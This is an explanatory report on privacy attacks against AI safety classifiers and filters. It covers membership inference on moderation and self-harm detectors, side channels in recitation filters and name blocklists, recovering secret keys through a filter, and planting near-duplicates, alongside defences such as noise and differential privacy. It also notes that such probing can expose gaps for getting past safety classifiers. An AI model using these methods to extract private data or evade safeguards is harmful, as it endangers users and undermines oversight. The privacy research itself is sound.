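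This set-up partly hides the examples that would otherwise leak the most. If the probe's score for a request is ambiguous, the request goes to a second model that was not trained on the probe's labelled examples, so the verdict reveals nothing about them. If the probe has memorised the request, its score may be extreme enough that the request is not passed on. The attacker can see a difference only when the probe and the second model would give different verdicts.

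The probe's training data includes messages from real users. Kramár and colleagues took some of their harmless examples from random coding and chat traffic on a Google product, and removed personal information from the chats. Cybersecurity experts curated the short attack requests, and the multi-turn attacks were synthetic. Any real user's message in the training data was therefore in the harmless class. Discovering that a message was in the training data would show that Google had sampled it, but not that the user had done anything suspicious.

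Membership would also be difficult to infer from verdicts alone. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts in their tests. Suppose it made no mistakes on its training prompts. An attacker who guessed "member" whenever the probe correctly allowed a prompt would then be right only 50.35% of the time, if half the prompts were members. Altering the prompts might reveal more, but the attacker would have to make an ordinary request look like a cyberattack before the verdict changed.

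The training method's effect on privacy is less certain. Kramár and colleagues made 1,000 passes over the data, compared with at most three in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, yet saw little or no overfitting. A probe has far fewer weights than a guard model, so it has less capacity to memorise. But a linear probe with more weights than training examples can generally fit any set of labels, so its small size doesn't guarantee privacy.

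### What membership reveals when the text is synthetic

Anthropic trained its classifiers largely on text that no user wrote. Sharma and colleagues started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that permit some content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbid other content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests then wrote questions about both kinds of content, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and reworded the results, added known jailbreaks and had a model invent new ones. They also added harmless text collected from outside contractors. Cunningham and colleagues used the same kind of synthetic data for their classifiers that judge whole exchanges.

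A membership inference attack on synthetic text is difficult because the attacker must already have the text, which the developer may never have shown to anyone. An attacker could give similar rules to another model and generate thousands of candidates, but few would match the originals word for word. Even an exact match would not expose a user, because no user sent the message. The contractors are a partial exception, since some of their contributions could be members of the training set.

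The attacker might still learn what kinds of text the developer used in training, though not which individual texts. If the classifier is unusually confident about forbidden requests disguised as poems, but not about those disguised as computer code, the developer probably included the first disguise in training and may have missed the second. This information would be more useful for getting past the classifier than for invading someone's privacy. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of their method for security reasons, so Anthropic has an interest in keeping such information private.

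Training the classifier that reads Claude's replies could also store more of the text than its scores reveal. Its loss has two parts:

loss = λ × (loss on predicting the text) + (loss on the label, added up over every token)

where λ sets the weight of the first part. Makroo and colleagues found that classifiers trained to predict text can reveal much more about it than their label probabilities do. Users of Claude cannot query this part of the model, but someone who obtained the weights could.

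Synthetic training data can still contain information about real people. For categories with few examples, Markov and colleagues prompted GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with existing harmful texts to generate more. If a text in the prompt came from a user, the new one could repeat that user's phrases or circumstances. The team also generated self-harm examples from templates that specified details such as the narrator's age and the type of text, so those examples were not based on any individual user's message.

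Real accounts can also shape an entire synthetic conversation. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) generated conversations from patient profiles that drew on real mental-health narratives in a collection of Reddit posts, then used the conversations to test a safety system. If a developer trained a classifier on such conversations, an attacker who had one of the original posts could look for signs that its story was in the training data. The evidence would probably be weaker than for an exact copy, because the classifier would not have been trained on the post's own wording, but a sufficiently unusual story can identify someone however it is worded.

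### Detectors of self-harm and distress

Hughes and colleagues argue that detecting people in crisis requires authentic examples from vulnerable people. MindGuard, a pair of classifiers from the health company Sword Health, is a partial counterexample. For *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) worked with clinical experts to write about 300 scenarios, each specifying a patient's background, state of mind and way of talking. One language model played the patient and another played the therapist. A model then labelled each patient message as safe, a self-harm risk or a risk to others. Of the 5,812 messages, 62% were labelled safe.

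The resulting classifiers did slightly better than general-purpose guards. The larger one scored a random unsafe message above a random safe one 98.2% of the time, compared with 97.0% for a version of Llama Guard 3 of the same size. The test conversations came from ten psychologists who played patients, and only about 42 of the 1,134 messages were unsafe, so the result doesn't establish that a detector trained on synthetic text works as well on people actually in crisis. OpenAI's experience in 2022 suggests the gap could be large, although language models have since become much better at writing realistic text.

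Sword Health published MindGuard's weights, so an attacker can read its exact probabilities. The attacker also has an unusually good reference model in Qwen3Guard, the public model that Farinhas and colleagues fine-tuned to build MindGuard. Qwen3Guard could already classify unsafe text, unlike the ordinary language models that most guards start from, though an attacker would need to allow for the two models' different categories. A successful attack would mostly reveal how Sword Health had generated its data. It could expose a patient only if the language models that generated the data had repeated something from a real person's records. That risk depends partly on what the models that played the therapist had been trained on, since they were the company's own and fine-tuned for mental-health conversations.

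The same method would carry more risk with real conversations. MindGuard classifies each message in the context of all earlier ones. If every labelled message was a separate training example that included the earlier messages, the opening message of a ten-message dialogue appeared in ten examples, and the model processed it 30 times over three passes. A company that trained on its users' conversations this way would unintentionally repeat their opening messages.

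Outsiders would find it harder to determine whose words trained the classifiers inside the largest chatbots. According to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*, Claude.ai directs people to professional support when its self-harm classifier detects that they may need it. An outsider could paste a message into a new conversation and see whether Claude.ai offered that support. With ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, trained staff review a detection before anyone receives a message. An attacker would therefore see the staff's decision rather than the classifier's output, and could hardly repeat the test hundreds of times without attracting attention.

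The banner in the mental-health app Ash is easier to interpret because, according to *Beyond Simulations*, the classifiers that control it monitor the user's text and have no access to the chatbot's replies or internal state. The chatbot was trained on de-identified psychotherapy data, so an attacker looking for former therapy patients would have more reason to target the chatbot than the classifiers.

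Whether a company may train a detector on conversations it has flagged depends on the exact wording of its policies. For models hosted on Foundry, Microsoft says that it does not use prompts and responses to train its "base models". A separate safety classifier is not a base model, so this statement alone would not rule out training one on flagged conversations. Microsoft's promise for Azure AI Content Safety is broader because it covers the classifiers. The privacy policies for ChatGPT and Claude may make the same distinction, so a user who opts out of training the chatbot has not necessarily opted out of training its safety classifiers.

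### Comparison of the systems

In the table, "undisclosed" means that the provider names no source in its main document about the system. "Unconfirmed" means that the provider may name one elsewhere, for example in its privacy policy.

| System | What an outsider sees | Source of training data | Most feasible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | A flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each category | Public and licensed data, de-identified real-world data, synthetic text; products involved undisclosed | Score-based, with a published guard as reference or with quantile regression |
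| Azure AI Content Safety, built-in categories | Severity from 0 to 7, or 0, 2, 4 and 6 | Not customers' submitted texts; otherwise undisclosed | Label-only, by altering a text until its level changes |
| Azure AI Content Safety, custom categories | Depends on the customer's app | The customer's own examples | Usually label-only, through the app |
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | A refusal, or a reply that stops | Synthetic text, plus harmless text from contractors | Label-only; reveals the developer's methods more than a person |
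| Google's probes on Gemini | Whether the system intervenes | Expert-curated and synthetic requests, plus harmless user traffic | Label-only, with very weak evidence about users |
| MindGuard | Everything, since the weights are public | Synthetic dialogues from scenarios written with experts | Score-based, with Qwen3Guard as reference |
| Claude.ai self-harm classifier | An offer of support | Unconfirmed | Label-only |
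| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | A message to the contact, after staff review | Unconfirmed | None that looks practical |
| Ash's risk classifiers | A crisis banner | Unconfirmed | Label-only |

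## Filters that reveal data by what they block

The attacks described so far exploit what a classifier learned from its training examples. A filter that was never trained can also leak data if it compares new texts with a stored collection and visibly behaves differently when it finds a match.

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) calls this kind of leak a privacy side channel. The term "side channel" comes from cryptography, where an attacker can sometimes break a sound encryption scheme by timing the computer that runs it or studying its error messages. In machine learning, the leak comes from the parts around a model, such as the filters that clean its training data or check its outputs. These filters treat one text differently depending on whether another is present, so an attacker who controls the first text can learn about the second.

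### Blocking repeats of the training data

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and some developers add an output filter to prevent this. In the design that Debenedetti and colleagues study, the filter keeps an index of every run of, say, 20 tokens in the training data. Before the model emits a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete one of these runs. If so, it substitutes the most likely token that would not.

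If the system writes a run of 20 tokens, that run cannot have been in the training data, because the filter would have blocked it. Showing that a run was in the training data is harder, because when the system doesn't write it, the filter may have blocked it or the model may have generated other words.

If users can switch the filter off, the attacker can tell these explanations apart by giving the model the start of a passage with the filter off. If the model continues the passage correctly, the attacker turns the filter on and tries again. A different continuation means the passage is in the filter's index.

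If the filter is permanent, the attacker can repeat the passage in the prompt so that its ending is the obvious continuation. For a passage ABCD, the prompt is "ABCD ABCD ABC", which any capable model will continue with D. If D does not appear, the filter has almost certainly blocked it. This works even if the model has not memorised the passage, because the prompt contains it.

Some services give a reason when they stop generating text. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, a post on Google's developer forum, Martin_Phee described a Gemini model that kept stopping with the code "RECITATION" while processing public documents and cited a patent application as the source. According to a reply, the code means the output may resemble text from copyrighted sources in the model's training data.

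### The date in Copilot's filter

GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an optional filter in Copilot, the company's programming assistant, that blocks suggestions of 150 or more characters if they match public code. Debenedetti and colleagues used this filter to estimate when GitHub had last collected Copilot's training data. They took code that programmers had added at various dates to tqdm, a popular open-source library, and tested whether Copilot could reproduce it with the filter on. Copilot could reproduce all the code added after October 2021, but only some of the older code. They concluded that the training data ended around October 2021, and noted that other OpenAI models of the time had the same cut-off.

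The test dates the filter's index, which may differ from the training set. According to GitHub's current documentation, the filter compares suggestions with an index of all public repositories on GitHub, which is refreshed every few months. Microsoft offers a similar filter that uses GitHub's matching service, and in an older version of its *Quickstart* for that filter, it gives the index's end date as November 6, 2021. That is close to the estimate, so the attack probably dated the index accurately. GitHub may have collected the training data at the same time, but the experiment cannot establish this. Finding the index date also doesn't require an attack, because Microsoft publishes it. A later version of the documentation gives it as April 6, 2023.

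### Secret keys that the model never saw

An attacker who can test membership reliably can also recover unknown text, one token at a time. The attacker starts from a known opening, tries every possible next token, keeps the one the filter blocks, and repeats.

Debenedetti and colleagues simulated this with GPT-Neo, a family of open language models. They built a filter from the models' training data and added 1,000 OpenSSH private keys (secret codes that give access to servers) that the models had not been trained on. Starting from the standard line that opens such a key, the attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using an average of roughly 340,000 queries.

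The test of each token was right more than 99.9% of the time, but with 10,000 possible tokens at each step, an error rate of 0.1% would still leave about ten false candidates. The attacker therefore follows the candidates one by one, starting with the tokens that are most common in random text of this kind. The attacker can soon rule out a wrong choice because the filter blocks none of its continuations.

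The attack recovered 90.3% of the keys from the smallest model and 89.8% from the largest, which has more than 20 times as many weights. One would expect such similar rates if the leak came from the filter rather than the model's memory. Training the model with differential privacy would not have prevented the leak, because the filter would still have blocked exact matches.

The attack is harmful only if the index contains private text. GitHub's index covers public repositories, so a match reveals that someone published the code, which anyone could already check. Other developers could also avoid exposing people by building the index from public text alone, but the filter would then not stop the model from repeating private text.

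### Names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that conversations broke off whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a hard-coded filter was stopping the chatbot's output before it reached the user. People tried other names and soon found more that had the same effect, which revealed part of a private blocklist. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists six.

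The filter did not show why a name was on the list. OpenAI told reporters that a tool had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection, according to the Deccan Herald. The company said it had fixed the error. When a company does block names on request, the block reveals that someone made a request.

A blocklist of whole messages would expose more. Suppose a company stores the exact text of messages that its reviewers judged dangerous, so that it can catch repeats. Someone with a copy of a message could submit it to test whether it is on the list. One query would be enough if the list uses exact matching and its blocks look different from ordinary classifier verdicts.

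### Detectors that remember everyone's queries

Label-only attacks send slightly altered copies of an input, which a detector can look for. Because an attacker can spread these copies across many accounts, some detectors pool the queries of all users. Blacklight, a detector from 2022, stores a fingerprint of each query and rejects any new query whose fingerprint is too similar to an earlier one.

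Debenedetti and colleagues showed that when a detector rejects repeated queries, one user can check what others have sent. They submitted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to stand for other people's queries, then tested those images and 1,000 new ones. The detector rejected every image submitted earlier and accepted every new one. The attack reveals past queries rather than training data. A model alone could not leak this information, because it keeps no record of queries.

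If a mental-health chatbot had a detector like this, someone with a copy of a despairing message could find out whether anyone had sent it. The result would mean much more for a long, specific message than for a common one such as "I can't sleep". The attacker would have only one clean attempt per message, because testing a message would add it to the history.

Keeping a separate history for each user would close the leak but bring back the problem of multiple accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, having the detector reject a query only after it has received a random number of similar ones.

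Suppose this number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, and the detector keeps it fixed for each group of similar queries. The attacker resends the message until the detector rejects it. If nobody had sent it before, the detector accepts between 1 and 10 copies. If one person had sent it once, the detector accepts between 0 and 9. When both cases are equally likely, the attacker's best guess is right only 55% of the time because these ranges overlap so much. An attacker who needs hundreds of altered copies would still be caught. But if the person had sent the message ten times, the detector would always reject the attacker's first copy, so the random threshold would give no protection.

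Some tools for detecting AI-written text have the same weakness. They store everything a chatbot writes and check whether a submitted text resembles any of it, so anyone can test whether the chatbot gave another user a particular answer.

### Planting copies for the developer to delete

Developers often remove duplicates from training data, which usually improves privacy because repeated examples leak more. But removing duplicates also means that adding one text can cause another to be deleted.

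Suppose an attacker can add texts to a training set and wants to know whether it already contains "lol I'm so done with everything". The attacker plants a copy with the wrong label, "safe". If the developer deletes every copy of a repeated text, the planted copy stays in the set only if the original was absent. The attacker then checks whether the classifier has learned the wrong label. This is much easier than looking for the original, because mislabelled examples leave an unusually clear trace.

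Many developers keep one copy of each repeated text and also remove near-copies. Against this method, Debenedetti and colleagues plant several items that each resemble the target but do not resemble one another, like spokes around a hub. They worked with images, which the duplicate filter represents as vectors. The filter treats two images as duplicates if the cosine of the angle between their vectors is at least some threshold α. The attacker aims for planted vectors of the form

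planted vector = α × (target's vector) + √(1 − α²) × (a direction of its own)

where the vectors have length 1 and the extra directions are at right angles to the target's vector and to each other. Each planted image then has a similarity of α to the target, but only α² to any other planted image. With the threshold of 0.9 used in the experiment, these values are 0.9 and 0.81. If the target is absent, all the planted images survive. If it is present, the filter treats them as its duplicates and removes most of them.

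The table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, for 250 target images from CIFAR-10.

| What the developer removes | Planted images per target | LiRA | Attack through the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies of a repeated image | 1 | 2.7% | 98.0% |
| All exact copies but one | 1 | 2.7% | 40.9% |
| All near-copies but one | 8 | 2.9% | 90.4% |

The middle row is lower because the planted copy has an even chance of being the one the developer keeps. Planting mislabelled copies also helps an attacker when there is no duplicate filter, but far less. The best earlier attack of this kind found 6.3% of members when the developer removed nothing.

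Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a text version of the attack that recovers a missing detail, such as the medical condition on an otherwise known form. For each possible condition, the attacker plants fragments of the form with unique marker phrases at either end. Only the fragments with the right condition match the real form, so the filter cuts them out and leaves their two markers side by side. A language model trained on the filtered data will assign an unusually high probability to that pair of markers.

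### Why private training did not help

Differential privacy limits how much one training record can change a model, and a lower epsilon means a stricter limit. To test whether the limit still holds when duplicates are removed from the data, Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-copies of one CIFAR-10 image, removed duplicates and trained 128 models with DP-SGD, the standard method of private training. The original data included the target image for only some of the models. They used the attack's success at telling the two groups of models apart to calculate the smallest epsilon that the whole system could have had.

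| Epsilon according to the training method | Epsilon of the whole system |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 7.5 |
| 1.5 | at least 17 |
| 3 | at least 22 |

DP-SGD adds enough noise to hide a change of one record in its input. But here the developer removed duplicates first, so adding the target to the collected data changed 256 records in the data that reached DP-SGD. The noise was far too weak to hide a change that large. The calculated epsilon was correct for the filtered data, but the people whose records the developer collected need a guarantee that covers the filtering too.

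Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, worked out how much epsilon can rise when a developer prepares data without privacy protection. For removing duplicates before a simple private calculation (the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise to a result), their bound comes down to

epsilon of the whole system ≤ ε × (1 + p)

where ε is the nominal value and p is twice the size of the largest cluster of near-copies. If no cluster has more than three members, a nominal epsilon of 1 becomes at most 7. Hu and colleagues describe the extra cost as minimal for well-behaved data, but this example shows that even small clusters can weaken the guarantee considerably. In a hub-and-spoke dataset, one new record can affect all the others, and the bound becomes useless.

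They propose checking the data before training. The system estimates how many records would have to change for the data to become dangerous in this way, adds noise to that number, and refuses to train if the result is too low. Hu and colleagues worked out the full method for a different preparation step, which compresses data into fewer dimensions, and state that it also works for others. An attacker who planted a hub and spokes could then stop the training, but should learn little from this.

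Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because they consider leaving them in much riskier. Their attack also requires an attacker to plant data, whereas ordinary duplicates increase memorisation on their own.

### Private data used only to choose public data

A company could try to avoid these problems by using its users' conversations only to select similar texts from a public collection, then training only on those texts. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on images in *Curation Leaks* and found that it still reveals membership.

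One of the attacked methods scores each public image by its similarity to the nearest private image and keeps the highest-scoring images. The attacker adds images to the public collection, each close to one private image and far from the rest, with an unrelated caption such as "ratatouille". If the finished model associates the picture with ratatouille, the company must have selected the planted image, probably because the matching image was in its private data.

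With 100 private satellite photographs, the attack found up to 21.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. That figure assumes the attacker can always tell from the model whether the company selected a planted image, so a real attacker would probably find fewer members. Wahdany and colleagues confirmed separately that a few planted images leave a detectable trace, but they did not train a model for each test, to save computation.

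Many private images had no effect on the selection. In a medical dataset, 98% of the private images were not the nearest match for any public image, so the attacker had to plant images to learn about them. Adding noise to the similarity scores gave more dependable protection. In a test on CIFAR-10, it reduced the share of members found from 98.4% to 5.4% with an epsilon of 100, and to 1.1% with an epsilon of 10. Guessing would find 1%. The harm this noise does to the finished model is largely unexplored.

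### Which safety systems are exposed

Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and the classifiers that guard Claude and Gemini compute their verdicts from the text and a fixed set of weights. Their developers describe them as not looking up other people's messages, so the attacks on output filters and query histories do not apply to them. If a company put a blocklist or a shared history in front of such a classifier, the combined system would leak whatever that component leaks. A moderation system that compares each new message with past cases and shows the user whether it found a match would likewise leak information about those cases.

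Histories that cover only one user are safer. When ChatGPT uses a person's earlier chats to interpret a new message, a stranger with another account cannot probe those chats. Someone with access to the person's account might be able to probe them, including any deleted chats that the system still uses.

Developers commonly remove duplicates from training sets, including those for safety classifiers, but an outsider would find it difficult to carry out the attack on a safety classifier. The attacker has to get texts into the training set, preferably with wrong labels. A company's annotators would usually label the texts correctly, and few of the texts would reach them. In the experiment by Markov and colleagues, OpenAI's selection method kept about 0.4% of the texts it scored, so an attacker would need around 250 average texts in the pool for one to be selected. Developers who build classifiers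 from public datasets or scraped web pages are easier targets, though the texts at risk are then usually public already.

OpenAI and the Qwen team checked the labels in one half of their data with models trained on the other half. This can create a similar dependence, so one person's message can slightly affect what happens to someone else's. Nobody appears to have measured whether an attacker could exploit this, but a developer who cleaned data this way and then trained a classifier with differential privacy would have to account for the cleaning when calculating epsilon.

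## Noise, paraphrase and differential privacy as defences

A developer who trains a classifier on sensitive conversations can try to protect those conversations by changing the training data, the training method or the outputs. Changing the outputs is easiest because it needs no retraining, but anyone who obtains the weights can bypass this protection. Differentially private training provides a privacy guarantee that holds even if someone obtains the weights, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

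### Finding and rewording the exposed messages

Boundary examples were not detectably farther from their nearest neighbours than other texts were, so a filter that removes unusual texts would probably miss most of them. Hughes and colleagues had hoped that a developer could recognise boundary examples by their content and filter them out.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that content-based filtering does not work, but they did not test this by removing texts and retraining. A developer can still use boundary selection to list the exposed texts. Correcting the mistaken labels on that list should improve both privacy and accuracy. Deleting the ambiguous texts would be riskier, because a distress classifier needs examples of veiled messages.

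Paraphrasing gave better results. Hughes and colleagues had another language model reword training texts until the training set was two or four times its original size. Doubling the set lowered the boundary attack's AUC by 0.08 and quadrupling it lowered the AUC by 0.10, and the classifiers also became more accurate. No other defence they tested improved both privacy and accuracy. They attribute the gains to the classifier spreading what it learns over several wordings instead of memorising one.

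The drop is about as large as the margin of error on one of Hughes and colleagues' AUCs, so a larger test is needed to confirm it. That test should also let the attacker adapt. An attacker who suspects paraphrasing could reword the candidate message several times, query every version and average the scores. Hughes and colleagues do not report such an attack.

In *SOFT*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) replace exposed training texts instead of adding to them. They fine-tune a model briefly, use its losses to select the most influential texts, and replace those with paraphrases before continuing. The developer chooses how many texts to replace. The paper reports that attacks on Pythia models became much weaker while performance stayed competitive, but these models learned to generate text, not to classify it. Paraphrasing is harder for a safety classifier because the label of an ambiguous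 message can depend on its exact words. If a paraphrase turns "I'm so done with everything" into "I have finished all my tasks", the original label no longer fits, and the classifier learns from a wrong label.

### Noise on the scores

A two-label classifier computes a raw score for each label and then converts the two scores into probabilities. Hughes and colleagues added random noise to each raw score, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. On the logit scale that LiRA uses, the effect is

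φ(returned p) = φ(p) + η₁ − η₂

where η₁ and η₂ are the two noise values. If the noise has scale σ, their difference has a standard deviation of 2σ.

At noise scales up to 0.1, the boundary attack's AUC fell by 2 to 5 percentage points and accuracy fell by less than one point. At a scale of 0.5, the AUC against the smallest Llama fell from 0.87 to 0.70, which is still a substantial leak. If a classifier gives a hard message's label a probability of 0.70 when it trained on the message and 0.30 when it did not, the two values are 1.7 apart on the logit scale. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would leave the two cases easy to tell apart, while a standard deviation of 1.0 would make them overlap considerably.

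Noise mainly harms verdicts on ambiguous messages. At a scale of 0.5, it reverses the verdict on a message with a probability of 0.90 in about 2% of queries, and on a message with a probability of 0.60 in about 31%. Most messages are easy to classify, so these reversals have little effect on average accuracy. In a distress detector, the same veiled message might trigger a crisis banner on one attempt and not on the next.

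Adding Laplace noise to a classifier's output does not guarantee differential privacy, although such noise is a standard tool for achieving it. The guarantee requires a limit on how much one training record can change the output, and ordinary training sets no such limit.

### Averaging the noise away

An attacker can reduce the noise by sending the same message many times and averaging the answers. With *n* queries, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 2σ to 2σ/√n. At a scale of 0.5, averaging 100 queries leaves as much noise as a single query at a scale of 0.05, which is within the range where Hughes and colleagues found only a small effect. At ten cents per thousand queries, 100 queries cost one cent per message. Hughes and colleagues averaged their results over 50 draws of the noise to get stable estimates, but their attacker never combined several answers about one message.

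Adding fresh noise for each query can make a service that returns only verdicts leak more. Repeating an input would otherwise give the same verdict every time, but noise can change the verdict, and an attacker can estimate the hidden score from how often that happens.

Designers of similar defences know that attackers can repeat a query to average out the noise. Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, add more noise to confident answers than to uncertain ones. They assume that attackers rarely repeat a query, and suggest storing each noisy answer to return if the query is repeated. *MemGuard* (2019) avoids storage by seeding the random choice with a hash (a short code derived from the input), so identical inputs always get the same answer. The service rounds the input's values before hashing so that an attacker cannot get a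 new answer by changing a picture imperceptibly.

Text makes this harder because an added space or full stop produces a new hash, and therefore new noise, while barely changing the classifier's score. The service could ignore spacing and punctuation, but an attacker could still swap "really" for "truly" or add a harmless sentence. The service must also mix a secret key into the hash, or an attacker who knew the method could compute the Laplace noise for a message and subtract it.

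*ADS-C* (2026), a study of how to stop people from copying a classifier through its outputs, recommends fixed noise because repeated queries then reveal nothing more, but notes that some kinds of fixed noise leave a lasting set of wrong answers. If a crisis detector misses a person's message for this reason, they will get no help however often they resend it.

*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on Diffix, a system that answered statistical questions about private databases and added fixed noise to its answers. The noise depended on the data, so an attacker could use it to infer private facts about individuals. Noise that depends only on the message and a secret key avoids that weakness. But it gives little protection to someone whose whole chat history the attacker holds, because each conversation gets its own noise value, and these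 average out over many conversations.

### Rounded scores, query limits and early stopping

Rounding the scores is simpler than adding noise, but it seems to achieve little. In tests for *MemGuard*, an attacker who rounded every probability to one decimal place was right 72.9% of the time on location data, and 73.0% without rounding. On hospital records and tissue images, rounding made the attack very slightly more accurate. Those classifiers had between 8 and 100 classes and had overfitted badly. A two-label classifier returns less information, so rounding could matter more. Rounding to one decimal place would hide the difference between 0.97 and 0.99 on an easy message, but not the difference between 0.90 and 0.40 on a hard one.

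An operator can go further and return only the verdict, but the label-only attacks showed that an attacker can learn nearly as much from verdicts as from scores. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call defences that blur or hide the scores "confidence masking", because these defences don't reduce how much the classifier has memorised.

Query limits slow attacks that need many queries. Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured how far shopping, hospital and similar records were from the classifier's decision boundary, using 10,000 queries for each. With a limit of 100 queries a day, an attacker with one account would need more than three months per record. But an attacker who can see scores needs only one query per message, and Peng and colleagues needed only one per image without scores. Query limits therefore work best alongside noise, because they stop the attacker from repeating queries to average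 the noise away.

Early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out examples stops improving. It takes almost no extra work, and Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, recommend it as a baseline that more complicated defences should beat. They found that adversarial regularisation, which trains a classifier to fool a built-in membership attack, did no better. But early stopping was not enough by itself for Hughes and colleagues, who used it for all their classifiers, with a check every ten training steps. It responds to the average held-out loss, which a few memorised messages hardly affect.

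### Training with differential privacy

DP-SGD, the standard method of differentially private training, changes each step of ordinary training.

1. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch. The gradient is the change to the weights that would reduce that example's loss fastest.
2. Clip the gradients, by shortening any that is longer than a fixed limit C to exactly C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add normally distributed noise whose size is proportional to C.
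4. Update the weights with the result, and add the step's privacy cost to a running total, from which a program called an accountant computes epsilon.

For a batch of B examples with gradients gᵢ, the update follows

(1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

Clipping most affects the examples that the boundary attack targets. In a two-label classifier, the size of an example's gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of its correct label. If p is 0.98 for the soup recipe and 0.15 for "lol I'm so done with everything", the message's gradient is about 43 times as large as the recipe's, other things being equal. Clipping removes most of that difference, and the noise hides much of the rest.

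Differentially private training adds noise only during training, so repeated queries cannot average it away. The guarantee covers the weights and anything computed from them, including scores, verdicts and the results of future attacks. Paraphrasing and early stopping also affect the weights, so any protection they give remains when the weights are published, but neither guarantees a limit on what an attacker can learn about a training example.

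### What the guarantee allows

Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. Training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001. Now let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to say "member" about a particular message. If D contains the message and D′ does not, the probability on the left is the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate. So

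true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The table applies this at a false-positive rate of 1%. The last two columns give the highest precision an attacker could reach.

| Epsilon | Most members an attack could find | Precision if half are members | Precision if a hundredth are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% | 7% |
| 8 | no useful limit | 99% | 50% |

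The bound holds for every message, including the most exposed one, because its probabilities are taken over repeated training runs rather than averaged over many people. But an epsilon of 2 is a weaker guarantee than it may sound, because it allows a positive result to multiply the odds of membership by up to 7.4. The headline attack on the distress classifier multiplied them by 3.8, and real attacks usually fall well short of the bound.

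The differential privacy guarantee applies to a single record, so it can be weaker for a person who contributed several. If someone contributed 20 conversations and the developer counts each as a separate record, an epsilon of 1 becomes as much as 20 for that person. Four copies of a rare message can likewise raise epsilon from 1 to as much as 4. Twelve monthly versions, each trained on the same conversations with an epsilon of 1, can add up to 12. Removing duplicates before training can weaken the guarantee further.

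A strict epsilon prevents some useful memorisation. For example, 30% of training runs might label a message correctly without having seen it, and 95% after training on it. With an epsilon of 1, the second figure could not exceed about 74%. According to Feldman, accuracy drops mainly on rare kinds of message, which in safety data may include unusual ways of hinting at self-harm.

### A film-review classifier with an epsilon of 2

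In *Improving Membership Inference Attacks against Classification Models*, Shachor, Razinkov and colleagues at IBM (2023) measured the downside of defending a text classifier. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a compact language model, to label 7,500 film reviews as positive or negative.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | AUC of one attack | AUC of many small attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
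| Full fine-tuning | 1.000 | 0.877 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| LoRA | 0.978 | 0.889 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Private LoRA, epsilon of 2 | 0.859 | 0.849 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Private training nearly closed the gap between training and test accuracy, but it raised the error rate from 11.1% with ordinary LoRA to 15.1%.

Shachor and colleagues' procedure casts doubt on the last column, which seems to show that the private classifier leaked almost as much as the ordinary one. It also casts doubt on their claim that the method is especially effective against defended models. They divided the data into subsets of 50 members and 50 non-members, trained an attack on half of each subset and scored it on the other half. For each subset they tried five ways of dividing it, ten types of attack model and three ways of scaling the inputs, then kept the best score and averaged these across subsets.

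Picking the best of many attempts raises the AUC even when none of the attacks work. With 25 members and 25 non-members, the AUC of a useless attack varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The 150 attempts are far from independent because the combinations overlap. If they were equivalent to about 30 independent attempts, the best AUC would average 0.67 by chance.

The same calculation also accounts for the weaker attack, which was selected in the same way but on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, where chance variation is much smaller. The best of 30 useless attacks would then have an AUC of about 0.54, close to the reported 0.53. Both results for the private classifier are therefore consistent with no leak. Choosing the attack on one part of the data and scoring it on a separate part would have settled whether there was one.

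### Private fine-tuning of language models

Several recent studies have tested private LoRA on larger models. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) covers the same 1-billion-weight Llama that Hughes and colleagues used for their smallest classifier. With an epsilon of 10, every attack's AUC was close to 0.5. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) reports that reducing epsilon from 10 to 0.1 on Llama 2 added little protection against the attacks tested, and that performance dropped noticeably even at 10. Private training also took 7 to 31 times as long.

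*JUMP* (2026) contains a matched comparison on scientific papers, using diffusion language models. Private LoRA lowered the attack AUC from 0.675 to between 0.502 and 0.529, with no steady improvement as epsilon fell from 20 to 0.01. But perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose steeply, from 4.7 without privacy to 7.1 at an epsilon of 20 and 18.7 at an epsilon of 1.

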